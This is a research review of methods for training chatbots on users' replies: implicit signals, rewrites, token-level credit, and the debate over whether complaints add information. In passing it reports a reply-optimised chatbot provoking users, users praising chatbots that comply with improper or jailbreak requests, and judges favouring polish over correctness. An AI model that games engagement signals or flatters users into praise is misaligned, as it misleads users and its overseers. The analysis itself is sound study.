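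Copying satisfied users makes sense in small talk, where both sides do the same job, but much less when someone asks for help with code, because the user's messages are not the kind the chatbot should write. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect users' suggestions to remain useful. However, the chatbot asked for those suggestions, and the user's spontaneous reaction only determined when it asked.

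In a sample of 200 suggestions, 53 percent were sentences the chatbot could have said verbatim. The rest were phrased as advice ("you could have said..."), gave instructions such as "answer the question about having children!", or offered several options. Even without cleanup, 20,000 suggestions helped about as much as 60,000 messages copied from satisfied users.

The chatbot was tested on picking out a person's real reply. For a version that started with 20,000 examples from conversations between people, adding 60,000 suggestions and 60,000 copied messages raised the score from 30.3 to 39.7 percent. A version that started with 131,000 such examples improved much less, from 44.7 to 46.3 percent.

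The researchers also considered having the chatbot ask for help whenever it was unsure what to say. Uncertainty would have been a poor predictor of mistakes, since about six in ten of these requests would have been unnecessary. Several replies are often equally good, so a chatbot can be unsure which to choose even when its choice would be fine.

### Counting replies and words

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages that Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot had sent between August 2022 and January 2023. They asked users for no feedback and used little of what users wrote, marking each message good or bad by a crude sign, such as whether the user replied at all, whether the reply was long, or whether it sounded joyful.

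A second program then learned to predict the mark from the conversation up to that point, without seeing the user's reply. BlenderBot itself was unchanged, but for each new message it now generated 20 candidates and sent the one that this program scored highest.

The table shows the results for each sign. The second column gives the percentage of comparisons in which paid raters preferred the new message, minus the percentage in which they preferred the original chatbot's. The other columns give the percentage of messages that a language model judged to be controversial, unfriendly or seeking information.

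| Sign of a good message | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17 | 9 | 32.5 |
| The user replied | −1 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12 | 17 | 12.5 | 46 |
| Reply of 5 words or more | +5 | 19 | 9.5 | 56 |
| Not negative, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13 | 6 | 60 |
| Positive, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6 | 41 |
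| Joyful, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 49 |

Choosing messages likely to get a reply made the chatbot more controversial without improving it. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was provoking users into answering. Choosing messages likely to get a long reply improved the chatbot most, but people also write at length when they are angry, and the share of unfriendly messages rose. The rise was only seven messages in 200, so it could be chance.

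Choosing messages that would get a joyful reply halved the share of controversial messages. But a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. Someone who wants to talk about an injustice is unlikely to sound joyful, even if the chatbot answers well.

Every sign also made the chatbot seek information more often, perhaps because a question is an easy way to get a reply. Part of the increase may come from choosing among 20 candidates, since the share of messages that sought information rose to 43 percent when the chatbot sent its most probable candidate.

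### Rereading the conversation

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, had a model judge from people's replies how well they had received its actions. They used a version of the matching game in which a person gives instructions and the model chooses. Both see the same ten abstract shapes. The person has to get the model to select three to five of them, using at most ten typed instructions, such as "select the butterfly".

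The model was IDEFICS2-8B, an open model that handles images as well as text. It began with a little training on games between people. Each round then had three steps:

1. The model played about 330 games with paid workers.
2. The original IDEFICS2-8B reread the text of the games, without the pictures, and labelled each action according to what the worker wrote next. "Good", "yes" or simply going on to the next shape counted as positive, and "no" or "undo" as negative.
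3. The researchers trained a new version on the actions with positive labels from all the rounds so far, and this version played the next round.

The original model could label the actions even though it was bad at the game, because seeing that "no, try again" is a complaint takes very little skill compared with deciding which shape looks like a butterfly.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
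|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won (%) | 31.4 | 55.1 | 66.9 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 81.9 |

The same 33 workers took part throughout, so the model's results might have improved because the workers got better at instructing it. To check, Chen and colleagues brought back the untrained version during the last round, and it won only 33.0 percent of its games. The improvement therefore came mostly from the training. Pairs of people still did better, winning all 50 of their games.

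Training on the negative labels as well did not help. After three rounds, the two versions trained only on positive labels won 74.0 and 78.7 percent of their games, while the four that also used negative labels won between 46.9 and 70.7 percent. A "no" rules out one selection but leaves many others. This is a problem for applying the method to ordinary chats, where complaints far outnumber praise. The game produced more positive labels because moving on to the next shape counted as approval, much as "okay" closes one stage of a task and opens the next.

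The labels were fairly accurate. Human annotators checked them and found that more than 90 percent of the actions labelled positive had received a positive or neutral response. The most common mistake was labelling an action negative when the worker was satisfied. This happened, for example, when the worker went on to the next shape without comment.

But the game made it unusually easy for workers to give accurate feedback. They knew which shapes they wanted, and the screen marked any wrong selection in red, so a "good" from them was strong evidence that the model had chosen correctly. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no such marking. The training also covered only this game, and Chen and colleagues think the model probably lost some of its other abilities.

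### Rewriting the answer for the user

Labeling a reply "negative" leaves out what the user said was wrong, such as a runny egg. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used that information by having the model rewrite its answer to do what the reply asked. In WildChat, the dataset they used, a language model classed 26.5 percent of users' messages as further attempts at the same request with some feedback, and only 1.25 percent as praise.

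In this method, called user-guided rewrites, the model rewrites its original answer using the user's feedback. For the egg, it might change "ten minutes" to "six minutes". A reward model removes any rewrite that it scores below the original, and further filters remove poor-quality examples. Preference training then makes the remaining rewrites more likely and the original answers less likely.

The model also receives a short summary of what the user has seemed to like in earlier chats, such as plain language or plenty of figures. It can therefore learn that an answer suits a certain kind of user without learning to give that answer to everyone.

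For requests with no feedback, Jin and colleagues developed user-based rewards. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores them using the summary of the user's tastes. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the pair for preference training. This method uses the person's earlier chats but doesn't need a reply to the current answer.

The researchers applied both methods to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The table compares the results with similar training that ignored the user. In the middle column, an LLM judge that had read the user's earlier chats compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The last column shows results from AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test not tailored to any user, in which an LLM judge compares answers with a reference model's, with a correction for length.

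| Training | Preferred for that user (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites guided by the user | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Rewards that ignore the user's tastes | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Rewards that use the user's tastes | 51.3 | 77.9 |

Rewrites guided by the user's feedback raised the first score by 19.5 points, while rewrites without it raised the score by 13.8. The feedback therefore accounts for at most 5.7 points, and perhaps less, because the unguided version also lacked the original answer. On AlpacaEval, the guided version was only half a point ahead. The user's tastes likewise added more to the first score (3.4 points) than to the second (0.9). Knowing about a user unsurprisingly helps most with that user, but most of the improvement came from parts of the training that didn't depend on that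 knowledge.

In a separate study, ten people preferred answers from the model trained on guided rewrites to the original Llama's in 72.6 percent of comparisons, and answers from the model trained with user-based rewards in 74.0 percent. They did not compare either model with the versions trained without user feedback.

Without filtering, guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points on the test that takes the user into account, compared with more than 20 with it. Jin and colleagues blame noise in the chats, including harmful requests and feedback that contradicts what the user had asked for earlier. So this way of learning from users works well only when developers filter the rewrites with a reward model, which they usually train on solicited ratings.

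Some of the noise may come from how the researchers prepared the data. The users had been talking to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced its answers with Llama's. A user who wrote "Make it shorter" may therefore have been replying to a long ChatGPT answer, while the data pairs the request with a short Llama answer the user never saw.

The researchers also tried guided rewrites on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed out faulty steps in 10,000 wrong solutions. A simulated user might say that step 3 seemed to contain an error, without correcting it. Llama's average on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. But the comments were based on step-by-step checks that people had already made, so the simulated users were much more reliable than real ones. The researchers also didn't test whether rewriting the solutions without the comments would have worked as well.

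### Giving each word its share of the blame

When the model rewrites an answer, it may change much more than the user complained about. Only one word in "Ten minutes" needs to change, but the rewrite might also have a different opening, a warning about hot water and a friendlier tone. Preference training then favours all of these changes together.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give each part of the original answer its own share of credit or blame instead. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The method compares these probabilities with and without the user's next message:

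1. Take the conversation, the chatbot's answer and the user's next message.
2. Go through the answer, and record how probable the model finds each token, given the conversation and the part of the answer before it.
3. Add the user's next message to the prompt, described as a future message that should guide the answer. Go through the same answer again and record the new probabilities.
4. For each token, divide the new probability by the old one and take the natural logarithm. This is the token's credit.
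5. Adjust the model so that tokens with positive credit become more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely, in proportion to the credit.

In symbols, with x for the conversation, o for the user's next message, and "earlier tokens" for the part of the answer already written:

credit of a token = ln [ P(token | x, o, earlier tokens) / P(token | x, earlier tokens) ]

Suppose the chatbot wrote, "Boil it for ten minutes." Before the model sees the complaint, it gives "ten" a probability of 0.40. With "No, I wanted it runny" in the prompt, the probability falls to 0.10. The ratio is 0.25, so the credit is about −1.39. "Boil" falls only from 0.40 to 0.39, for a credit of about −0.03. Training therefore pushes about fifty times harder against "ten" than against "Boil". A token that rose from 0.10 to 0.40 would get +1.39. (The probabilities are invented.)

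Nobody has to classify the reply as praise or complaint, or work out which words it refers to. This partly solves the problem of a user who writes "that's wrong" under a six-paragraph answer. But the method is limited by the model's own understanding. If the model can't tell what was wrong even after reading the complaint, training may penalize the wrong words, or none in particular.

The method is a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Both are the same model, but only the teacher has the user's next message in its prompt. If the model wrote the answer itself, adjusting each token's probability according to its credit has the same effect, on average, as moving all the model's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

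### Results on real chats

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations with signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. Of its roughly 20,000 conversations, 14,000 continued past the first answer, and in these, users replied to about 50,000 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models being trained learned from reactions to other models' mistakes. The researchers call their calculation an approximation in this case.

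The table gives the scores of four small open models before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. ArenaHard's "hard" prompts are mostly mathematics and code, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The last row shows the effect of training on an unselected set of chats.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard | ArenaHard, creative | MMLU-Pro |
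|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, unselected chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

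Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. Qwen3-4B made the largest single gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts. The Olmo models improved by less than two points on every test, and sometimes not at all. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best for models that are good at interpreting users' follow-up messages. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

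The models did not improve by copying the GPT answers, since training Qwen3-4B only to imitate them lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. But this test doesn't show how much the users' messages contributed. To measure that, the researchers could have trained another copy with the messages shuffled between chats, so that each answer was paired with somebody else's reply. If that copy had also improved, the benefit would have come from something other than what the users wrote.

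WildFeedback contains about 3 percent of WildChat, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations picked at random from the full collection. With the random conversations, the gain on AlpacaEval fell from 2.6 points to 1.4, and the gain on IFEval fell from 1.1 to 0.6. On hard prompts, a 1.5-point gain became a 0.6-point loss. Selecting chats that contain feedback helps, though training on random chats did little harm.

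Part of the reason may be that the method mostly ignores irrelevant replies. In one example, a chatbot drafts a friendly email to a colleague and the user then asks, "What is 27*4?" The question gives the model no reason to change the email, so the probabilities hardly change and the credit is close to zero throughout. When the user instead asks for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Just" get strongly negative credit. These examples are illustrations the researchers chose, so they don't show how often the method gets this right in ordinary chats. Occasionally a change of subject produced slightly positive credit, as if the user had approved of the answer.

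The method can also adapt a model to one person. In experiments, Qwen3-4B learned a simulated user's preference for short, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, an LLM judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85 percent of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. The simulated users were easier to learn from than people because they commented consistently and only on their preferences.

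### The link to what users want

Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect a whole answer's credit to its reward, meaning how much the user privately values it. Nobody can observe this reward directly, so the connection depends on two assumptions, which the researchers call idealized:

- Users choose their next message according to what they expect to gain from it. Compared with how often they would write it anyway, a message becomes exponentially more likely as its expected reward rises.
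- A model that sees the next message updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It favours each possible answer in proportion to how likely that answer was to lead to the message.

Under these assumptions, the average credit of an answer y in a conversation x is r(x, y) − ln Z(x, y), where r is the user's reward and Z is a normalizing term that averages the exponential of the reward over the messages users might send in that conversation. The researchers conclude that training on the credit can be seen as increasing the user's reward.

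But Z also depends on the answer, so an answer with more credit isn't necessarily one the user values more. If one answer is better than another by the same amount whatever the user writes next, r and ln Z rise equally and the credit stays the same.

The assumption about Bayes' rule also fits complaints badly. People are more likely to write "No, I wanted it runny" after "ten minutes" than after "six minutes". By Bayes' rule, the complaint is evidence that the answer was "ten minutes", so the model should assign "ten" a higher probability. But the method works only if the model treats the complaint as guidance, as the prompt instructs, and lowers the probability of "ten". The benchmark results therefore support the method better than the derivation does.

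### Changes for everyone and changes for one user

Training on the complaint about the runny egg could make the answers worse for people who want hard-boiled ones.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by splitting each reply into points and asking what each one means for the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every good answer must satisfy it, as with a factual correction, and a "Spec" if it only narrows down the good answers, as the runny egg does. Anything unclear, unrelated or contradictory is "Null", and the model learns nothing from it.

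Only the Fix points change how the model answers by default, through a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. The Spec points train a separate component that determines whether each finished answer needs further adjustment.

When Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from real chats in this way, it labeled 19.4 percent of the points Fix, 42.9 percent Spec and 37.7 percent Null. If those labels are correct, fewer than one in five points were a good reason to change the answers everyone gets. The objection that a complaint may reflect only one listener's needs therefore applies to a large share of real feedback.

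On a benchmark with simulated users, selective training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while applying hindsight to the whole reply raised it only to 49.6. But simulated users are unusually helpful. By Li and colleagues' standards, 97.0 percent of the simulated tasks contained fully usable feedback, compared with 50.4 percent of the real ones. Another model, Ministral3-14B, gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval after training on real chats.

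*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) stores an adjustment for each user without changing the shared model. The method compares the model's internal activity during its first answer with its activity after the user asks for changes, and averages the difference over many of that user's chats. When the same user asks something new, the method adds this average to the model's internal activity as it writes.

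A test of this method used 40 simulated users and topics that had not come up before. With the best setting, an LLM judge's ratings of Qwen3-8B rose from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap that size means the higher-rated player wins about four games in five. In a smaller test, a user's own adjustment beat other users' adjustments by only 32 to 72 points, depending on the setting. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from changes that most of the simulated users liked.

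### What happens to a bare "hmm"

None of these researchers tested their method on a reply of only "hmm". The answers in the table are inferred from how each method works.

| Method | Effect of "hmm" |
|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | If the user seems satisfied, the chatbot learns to say "hmm" itself in similar conversations. If not, it asks what it should have said. |
| Pang and colleagues | The chatbot's message counts as good if the sign is that the user replied. It counts as bad under every other sign, since they all require at least five words. |
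| Chen and colleagues | The model probably labels its action negative, because its instructions are to lean that way when a reply sounds neutral. The most successful version then leaves the action out of its training. |
| Jin and colleagues | If "hmm" counts as feedback, the model rewrites its answer with almost no guidance. The rewrite survives only if it passes the filters. |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | The probabilities probably change little, so the model learns little. If it takes "hmm" as doubt, it may blame words it was already unsure of. |
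| Li and colleagues | "Hmm" is too unclear to act on, so it counts as Null and changes nothing. |
| Wang and colleagues | Any change in the next answer becomes part of the user's average, where it has little effect unless similar changes keep occurring. |

If Ben had said "hmm" to Ana's directions, she could have asked him what was unclear. Only the oldest of these seven methods has the chatbot ask the user a question.

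## Whether users tell a model anything it could not find alone

When a user replies "No, I wanted it runny", the chatbot learns something it had no way of knowing. When a user replies "This code won't run", a good model could often find the fault by checking the code again. If most complaints are of this second kind, developers have little need for users' replies, because they could have a strong model review and fix old answers instead.

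In 2025, Liu and colleagues concluded that users' replies are noisy and often add little to what a stronger model can do alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues responded in September 2026 that complaints do help, but that the automatic judges researchers rely on do not detect the improvement.

### What users praise and criticise

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, using the five categories from the 2024 paper. In the LMSYS chats, 58 percent of second messages and 96 percent of messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback. In WildChat, the figures were 88 and 99 percent. Very little of the feedback was praise.

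The LMSYS percentages are too high for the site as a whole, because the labellers reused chats in which the 2024 study had already found feedback. Long conversations are also unrepresentative, since satisfied users can leave. But the pattern seems real. When Jin and colleagues had a language model classify messages across WildChat, it labelled 83 percent of those after the fifth turn as retrying a request and giving feedback.

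For a larger analysis, Liu's team used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback. From each collection, they took 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random, and scored them with a program that rates toxic language. The praised requests were slightly more toxic than the others in both collections. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise a chatbot for going along with an improper request. Many of the praised LMSYS requests were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its own rules.

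This result is a problem for anyone who wants to train on praise, although the difference was small and may depend on the site. On a quality scale based partly on how specific a request is, praised requests scored lowest in LMSYS but highest in WildChat. Complaints were rarely about refusals, which made up less than 3 percent of answers in every group. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints and asked whether their content (what the user says should change) is more useful than their polarity (the fact that the user is unhappy).

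### Rewriting a criticised answer

They took 1,000 criticised answers from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the original chatbots, write two replacements for each. It wrote one from the request, the old answer and the user's complaint, and the other from the request alone. A reward model then compared the answers twice, once with the complaint added to the request and once without it. The table shows how often the first answer in each pair won.

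| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer against old answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Answer using the complaint against old answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Answer using the complaint against fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The fresh answers beat the old ones more than 80 percent of the time, even though GPT-4o-mini was not given the user's complaint. Answers that used the complaint did no better than fresh ones when the scorer was given the complaint, and far worse when it wasn't.

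The 19 and 9 percent figures are easy to explain. A scorer given only "How long do I boil an egg?" has no basis for preferring an answer about runny yolks to one that covers soft and hard eggs. The 48 and 44 percent figures are more damaging, because the scorer's input included what the user wanted and it still didn't favour the answer written to provide it.

But the test may have understated the value of the complaints, for two reasons. First, GPT-4o-mini was given the old answer along with the complaint and may have kept some of that answer's faults, whereas the fresh version was written without the old answer. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the complaint and the old answer. Second, many of the complaints may not have been complaints. In the hand-labelled chats, 61 percent of the messages that the automatic search flagged as feedback were feedback, but only 30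 percent of those it flagged as negative were negative. If the user was actually making a new request, an answer that tried to satisfy it would be a worse answer to the old one.

### Training on the rewrites

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of GPT-4o-mini's answers at a time. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions scored out of ten, and on 500 questions from WildBench, a set of real requests about five times as long. GPT-4 judged the answers on both.

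| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: random requests, answered afresh | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: criticised requests, answered afresh | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: criticised requests, using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
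| WildChat: criticised requests, answered afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: criticised requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint beat answering the same requests afresh in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it did worse in all four, once by 20 points. Most of Mistral's improvement on each test came from copying a better model.

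The method from the 2024 paper, which trains on polarity alone by marking single answers as good or bad, gave mixed results. It helped Mistral in most cases but barely changed Vicuna's score on MT-Bench. Vicuna's WildBench score fell to 21.3 with LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat data.

Two reasons have been suggested for the split between the benchmarks. Training aimed at a model's failures may help with easy questions but not with hard ones. Or it may teach the model to look for wishes the user hasn't expressed, and so to follow clear instructions less closely. The second explanation seems more convincing. A training example would pair "How long do I boil an egg?" with an answer about runny eggs, but leave out the complaint that explains the answer. A model trained on many such pairs learns to guess what the user wants, which may help with short, vague questions but do harm when the user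 has already explained this in a long request. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The rewrites in the 2025 experiment by Jin and colleagues did no such damage, perhaps because the researchers filtered out the poor ones and told the model about the user's tastes. But the complaints again added little on standard tests. Rewrites that used them scored 51.2 on the benchmark Arena-Hard, and rewrites from scratch scored 50.0.

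### Errors planted on purpose

In ordinary chats, it is often unclear whether a complaint is justified or whether a new answer has dealt with it, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted the errors themselves. They took 500 difficult requests, including software, mathematics and logic problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model that they assumed were correct. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error. It reversed a cause and its effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number with a wrong one, or inverted a piece of logic. In one of the paper's examples, a command to delete inactive accounts loses the condition that limits it to those accounts, so it would delete every account.

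People checked 64 of the damaged answers and found that 92 percent were wrong, as intended. The researchers also damaged pieces of creative writing, but left these out of their main results because only 59 percent of those sampled were clearly wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual comment on how to fix each error. Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, then revised every damaged answer, once with the comment and once without. Both revisions started from the same damaged answer, so this test avoids the main flaw in the earlier comparison. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

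The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from ShareLM, a public collection of chats. They kept only complaints that another model classified as likely to improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. If someone asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, for example, the complaint was excluded because it reflected a personal preference.

| Issues resolved | With the comment | Without it |
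|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Planted errors, small model | 77.9% | 42.7% |
| Real complaints, large model | 89% | 70% |
| Real complaints, small model | 53% | 26% |

The paper's tables give slightly different figures for the small model on planted errors, from 49.2 to 80.8 percent, but the gain is more than 30 points either way. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, gained only 6 points in a smaller trial, from 48.5 to 54.7 percent.

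As expected, models fix more errors when told the fix. The right-hand column better shows what they can find alone. The large model repaired 86 percent of the planted errors when told only to improve its answer. It needed the comment in 205 of the 2,000 cases, about one in ten, while the small model needed it in 574. For a strong model, then, most of these comments pointed out something it could have found by looking again.

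### Why a judge may prefer the uncorrected answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier comparisons to show a benefit from users' comments to the judges. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro read each conversation, without the comment, and compare a revision written using the comment with one written without it. For the large model's revisions of real answers, Gemini chose the version written without the comment 55 percent of the time and the other version 33 percent of the time, with the rest ties.

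That isn't necessarily a mistake when both versions solve the problem, so the researchers looked only at cases where the commented version had solved it and the other had not. In those cases, the judge should always have chosen the commented version.

| Cases where only the commented version solved the problem | Number | Judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 205 | 54.6% |
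| Planted errors, small model | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, large model | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real complaints, small model | 274 | 54.0% |

Their explanation is that a model that can't find an error while revising an answer is also likely to miss it while judging one. To test this, they had the large model judge pairs of the small model's revisions in which only one revision had fixed the planted error. The large model chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time for errors it had been able to fix unaided, and 72.2 percent for errors it had fixed only with a comment.

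The judge also seems to favor polish. A model with no comment to act on focuses more on tone, layout and other matters of style. The researchers took answers that the large model had failed to correct and revised them again, with and without the comment. The judge preferred the revisions made without the comment by 57 percent to 29.

However, the paper's title overstates the problem by saying that language models "can not detect" this signal. When the judge compared damaged answers with the almost identical originals, it chose the original 97 to 99 percent of the time. It made so few mistakes that it must have been right about most of the 205 hard cases. So it can usually detect the error when little else differs, but overlooks it when the faulty answer is more appealing in other ways. The bias also varies between models. In the small trial with GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the corrected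 version in 95 percent of the cases where it should have.

The judge would probably do better if it could read the user's comment. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three LLM judges to find errors in text based on source documents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it scored well below the cheapest judge with them.

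Like those documents, a user's complaint contains something the answer has to respect. This fits the rewriting test on LMSYS, where showing the scorer the complaint raised the win rate from 19 to 48 percent. Both sides found that a judge who can't see the complaint favours answers written without it. This bias could account for the 19 percent, but it is a weaker explanation for the 48 percent, since the scorer was shown the complaint.

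### Weak points in the reply

The results on real complaints are much less reliable than those on planted errors. The researchers knew what was wrong when they had planted the error, but for real complaints they counted a revision as successful if it addressed what the user had said. That naturally favours revisions made with access to the complaint. If a user wrongly insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a revision that agrees would address the complaint but make the answer worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that the measure is only an approximation here.

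People also often disagreed with the model that applied it. The agreement score between them was 0.81 out of 1 on planted errors, but only 0.24 on 63 real cases. Such scores can be low when nearly all the cases fall into one category, so the model's decisions may be somewhat better than 0.24 suggests. But the same decisions determined which 215 and 274 real cases the judge "should" have got right, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been sound choices.

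The results also cover only about half of users' complaints, because the filter kept 47.9 percent and set the rest aside as personal or otherwise irrelevant to other users. Human checkers agreed with 86 percent of a sample of its decisions, so the filter seems to have worked fairly well. The planted errors are even less like ordinary use, since every comment on them was relevant and correct, whereas Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in only about half of real tasks.

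The most important limit is that nobody trained a model in this study. The models revised their answers after reading a complaint, as chatbots already do whenever a user objects. This shows that complaints help within a conversation, which few people doubted. The dispute is about whether training on complaints would improve the answers given to later users who haven't complained. The researchers expect their findings to hold in training, and the mostly modest gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues got by training on users' replies are some support for this.

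### "Wrong", "this part is wrong" and "do this instead"

For some of the planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried less helpful comments. Some identified the problem without solving it, and others said only that the answer was wrong.

| Comment | Example | Fixed by large model | Fixed by small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says it is wrong | "Nope." | 89.7% | 59.5% |
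| Names the problem | "Check your if statement." | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the fix | "It should be True, not False." | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Comments helped more as they became more specific, especially for the small model, which gained about 10 points when told only that it was wrong and 32 when told the fix. The large model could do more with a hint. On the smaller sample used for the vaguer comments, it fixed 81.7 percent of the errors without a comment, 84.9 percent when told it was wrong, and 90.9 percent when told what the problem was.

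Telling the model only that an answer was "wrong" didn't always help. When the error was a reversed cause and effect, the large model fixed 84.8 percent of the answers without that comment and 79.6 percent with it. The difference of about five percentage points could be chance, or the model, told that something was wrong but not what, may have changed a part that was right.

Real users don't often tell a model how to fix its answer. In the 2024 hand count, only 18 of the 92 unfavourable reactions were corrections, although some rephrased requests must also have made clear what to change. The top figures in the table therefore apply to unusually helpful users.

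Specific comments also have to be right. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers on the advice of a judge that hadn't seen the instructions the answers were meant to follow. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84 to 70 percent. Telling the system to revise without any advice raised the share to 87 percent, and giving it an accurate list of the requirements it had missed raised it to 90. Users at least know what they asked for, so they should mislead a model less often than that judge did. But if a developer gives detailed complaints more weight than vague ones, detailed complaints that are wrong will also get more weight.

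### What only the user knows

A careful enough model could have found many of the planted errors by itself, and models keep getting more careful. A model would find it much harder to discover alone that a user wants a runny egg or is cooking for a vegan. The 2026 study's filter for personal comments removed many complaints of this sort, so the study provides the least evidence about the information that is hardest for a model to work out without the user.

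*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,058 people to chat about tasks of their own choosing and privately note what they thought of the answers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to guess these reactions from the conversation, including the user's next message if there was one. An LLM judge scored how well the guesses matched the notes on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.54, about halfway between "minimal" and "partial" overlap.

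So users know things that strong models can't guess, but they don't type most of them. On the same kind of score, users' next messages got only 2.00 out of 5 for how much of the users' private thoughts they covered. In one example, a nervous traveller felt that a packing checklist was generic and that it ignored the conference she was going to, but her next message only asked for a structured breakdown.

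The researchers trained a small model on answers rewritten using these private notes, and it scored 48.1 percent on Arena-Hard. A copy trained on rewrites guided by what people had typed scored 43.6 percent, and the original model scored 22.5 percent. The researchers also found more than twice as many unsatisfactory answers using the notes, so the advantage may come partly from having more examples. They did not train a copy on rewrites made without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from users.

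Even in private notes, people can't report a failure they haven't noticed. In simulations from *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), customers who couldn't see whether an agent had done its task often thanked it when it had failed.

### An experiment that could settle it

Each existing study has a limitation. Liu and colleagues trained models on rewrites, but only the rewrites that used complaints were made with access to the old answer. The 2025 study by Jin and colleagues has the same limitation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues made a cleaner comparison but did not train models on it.

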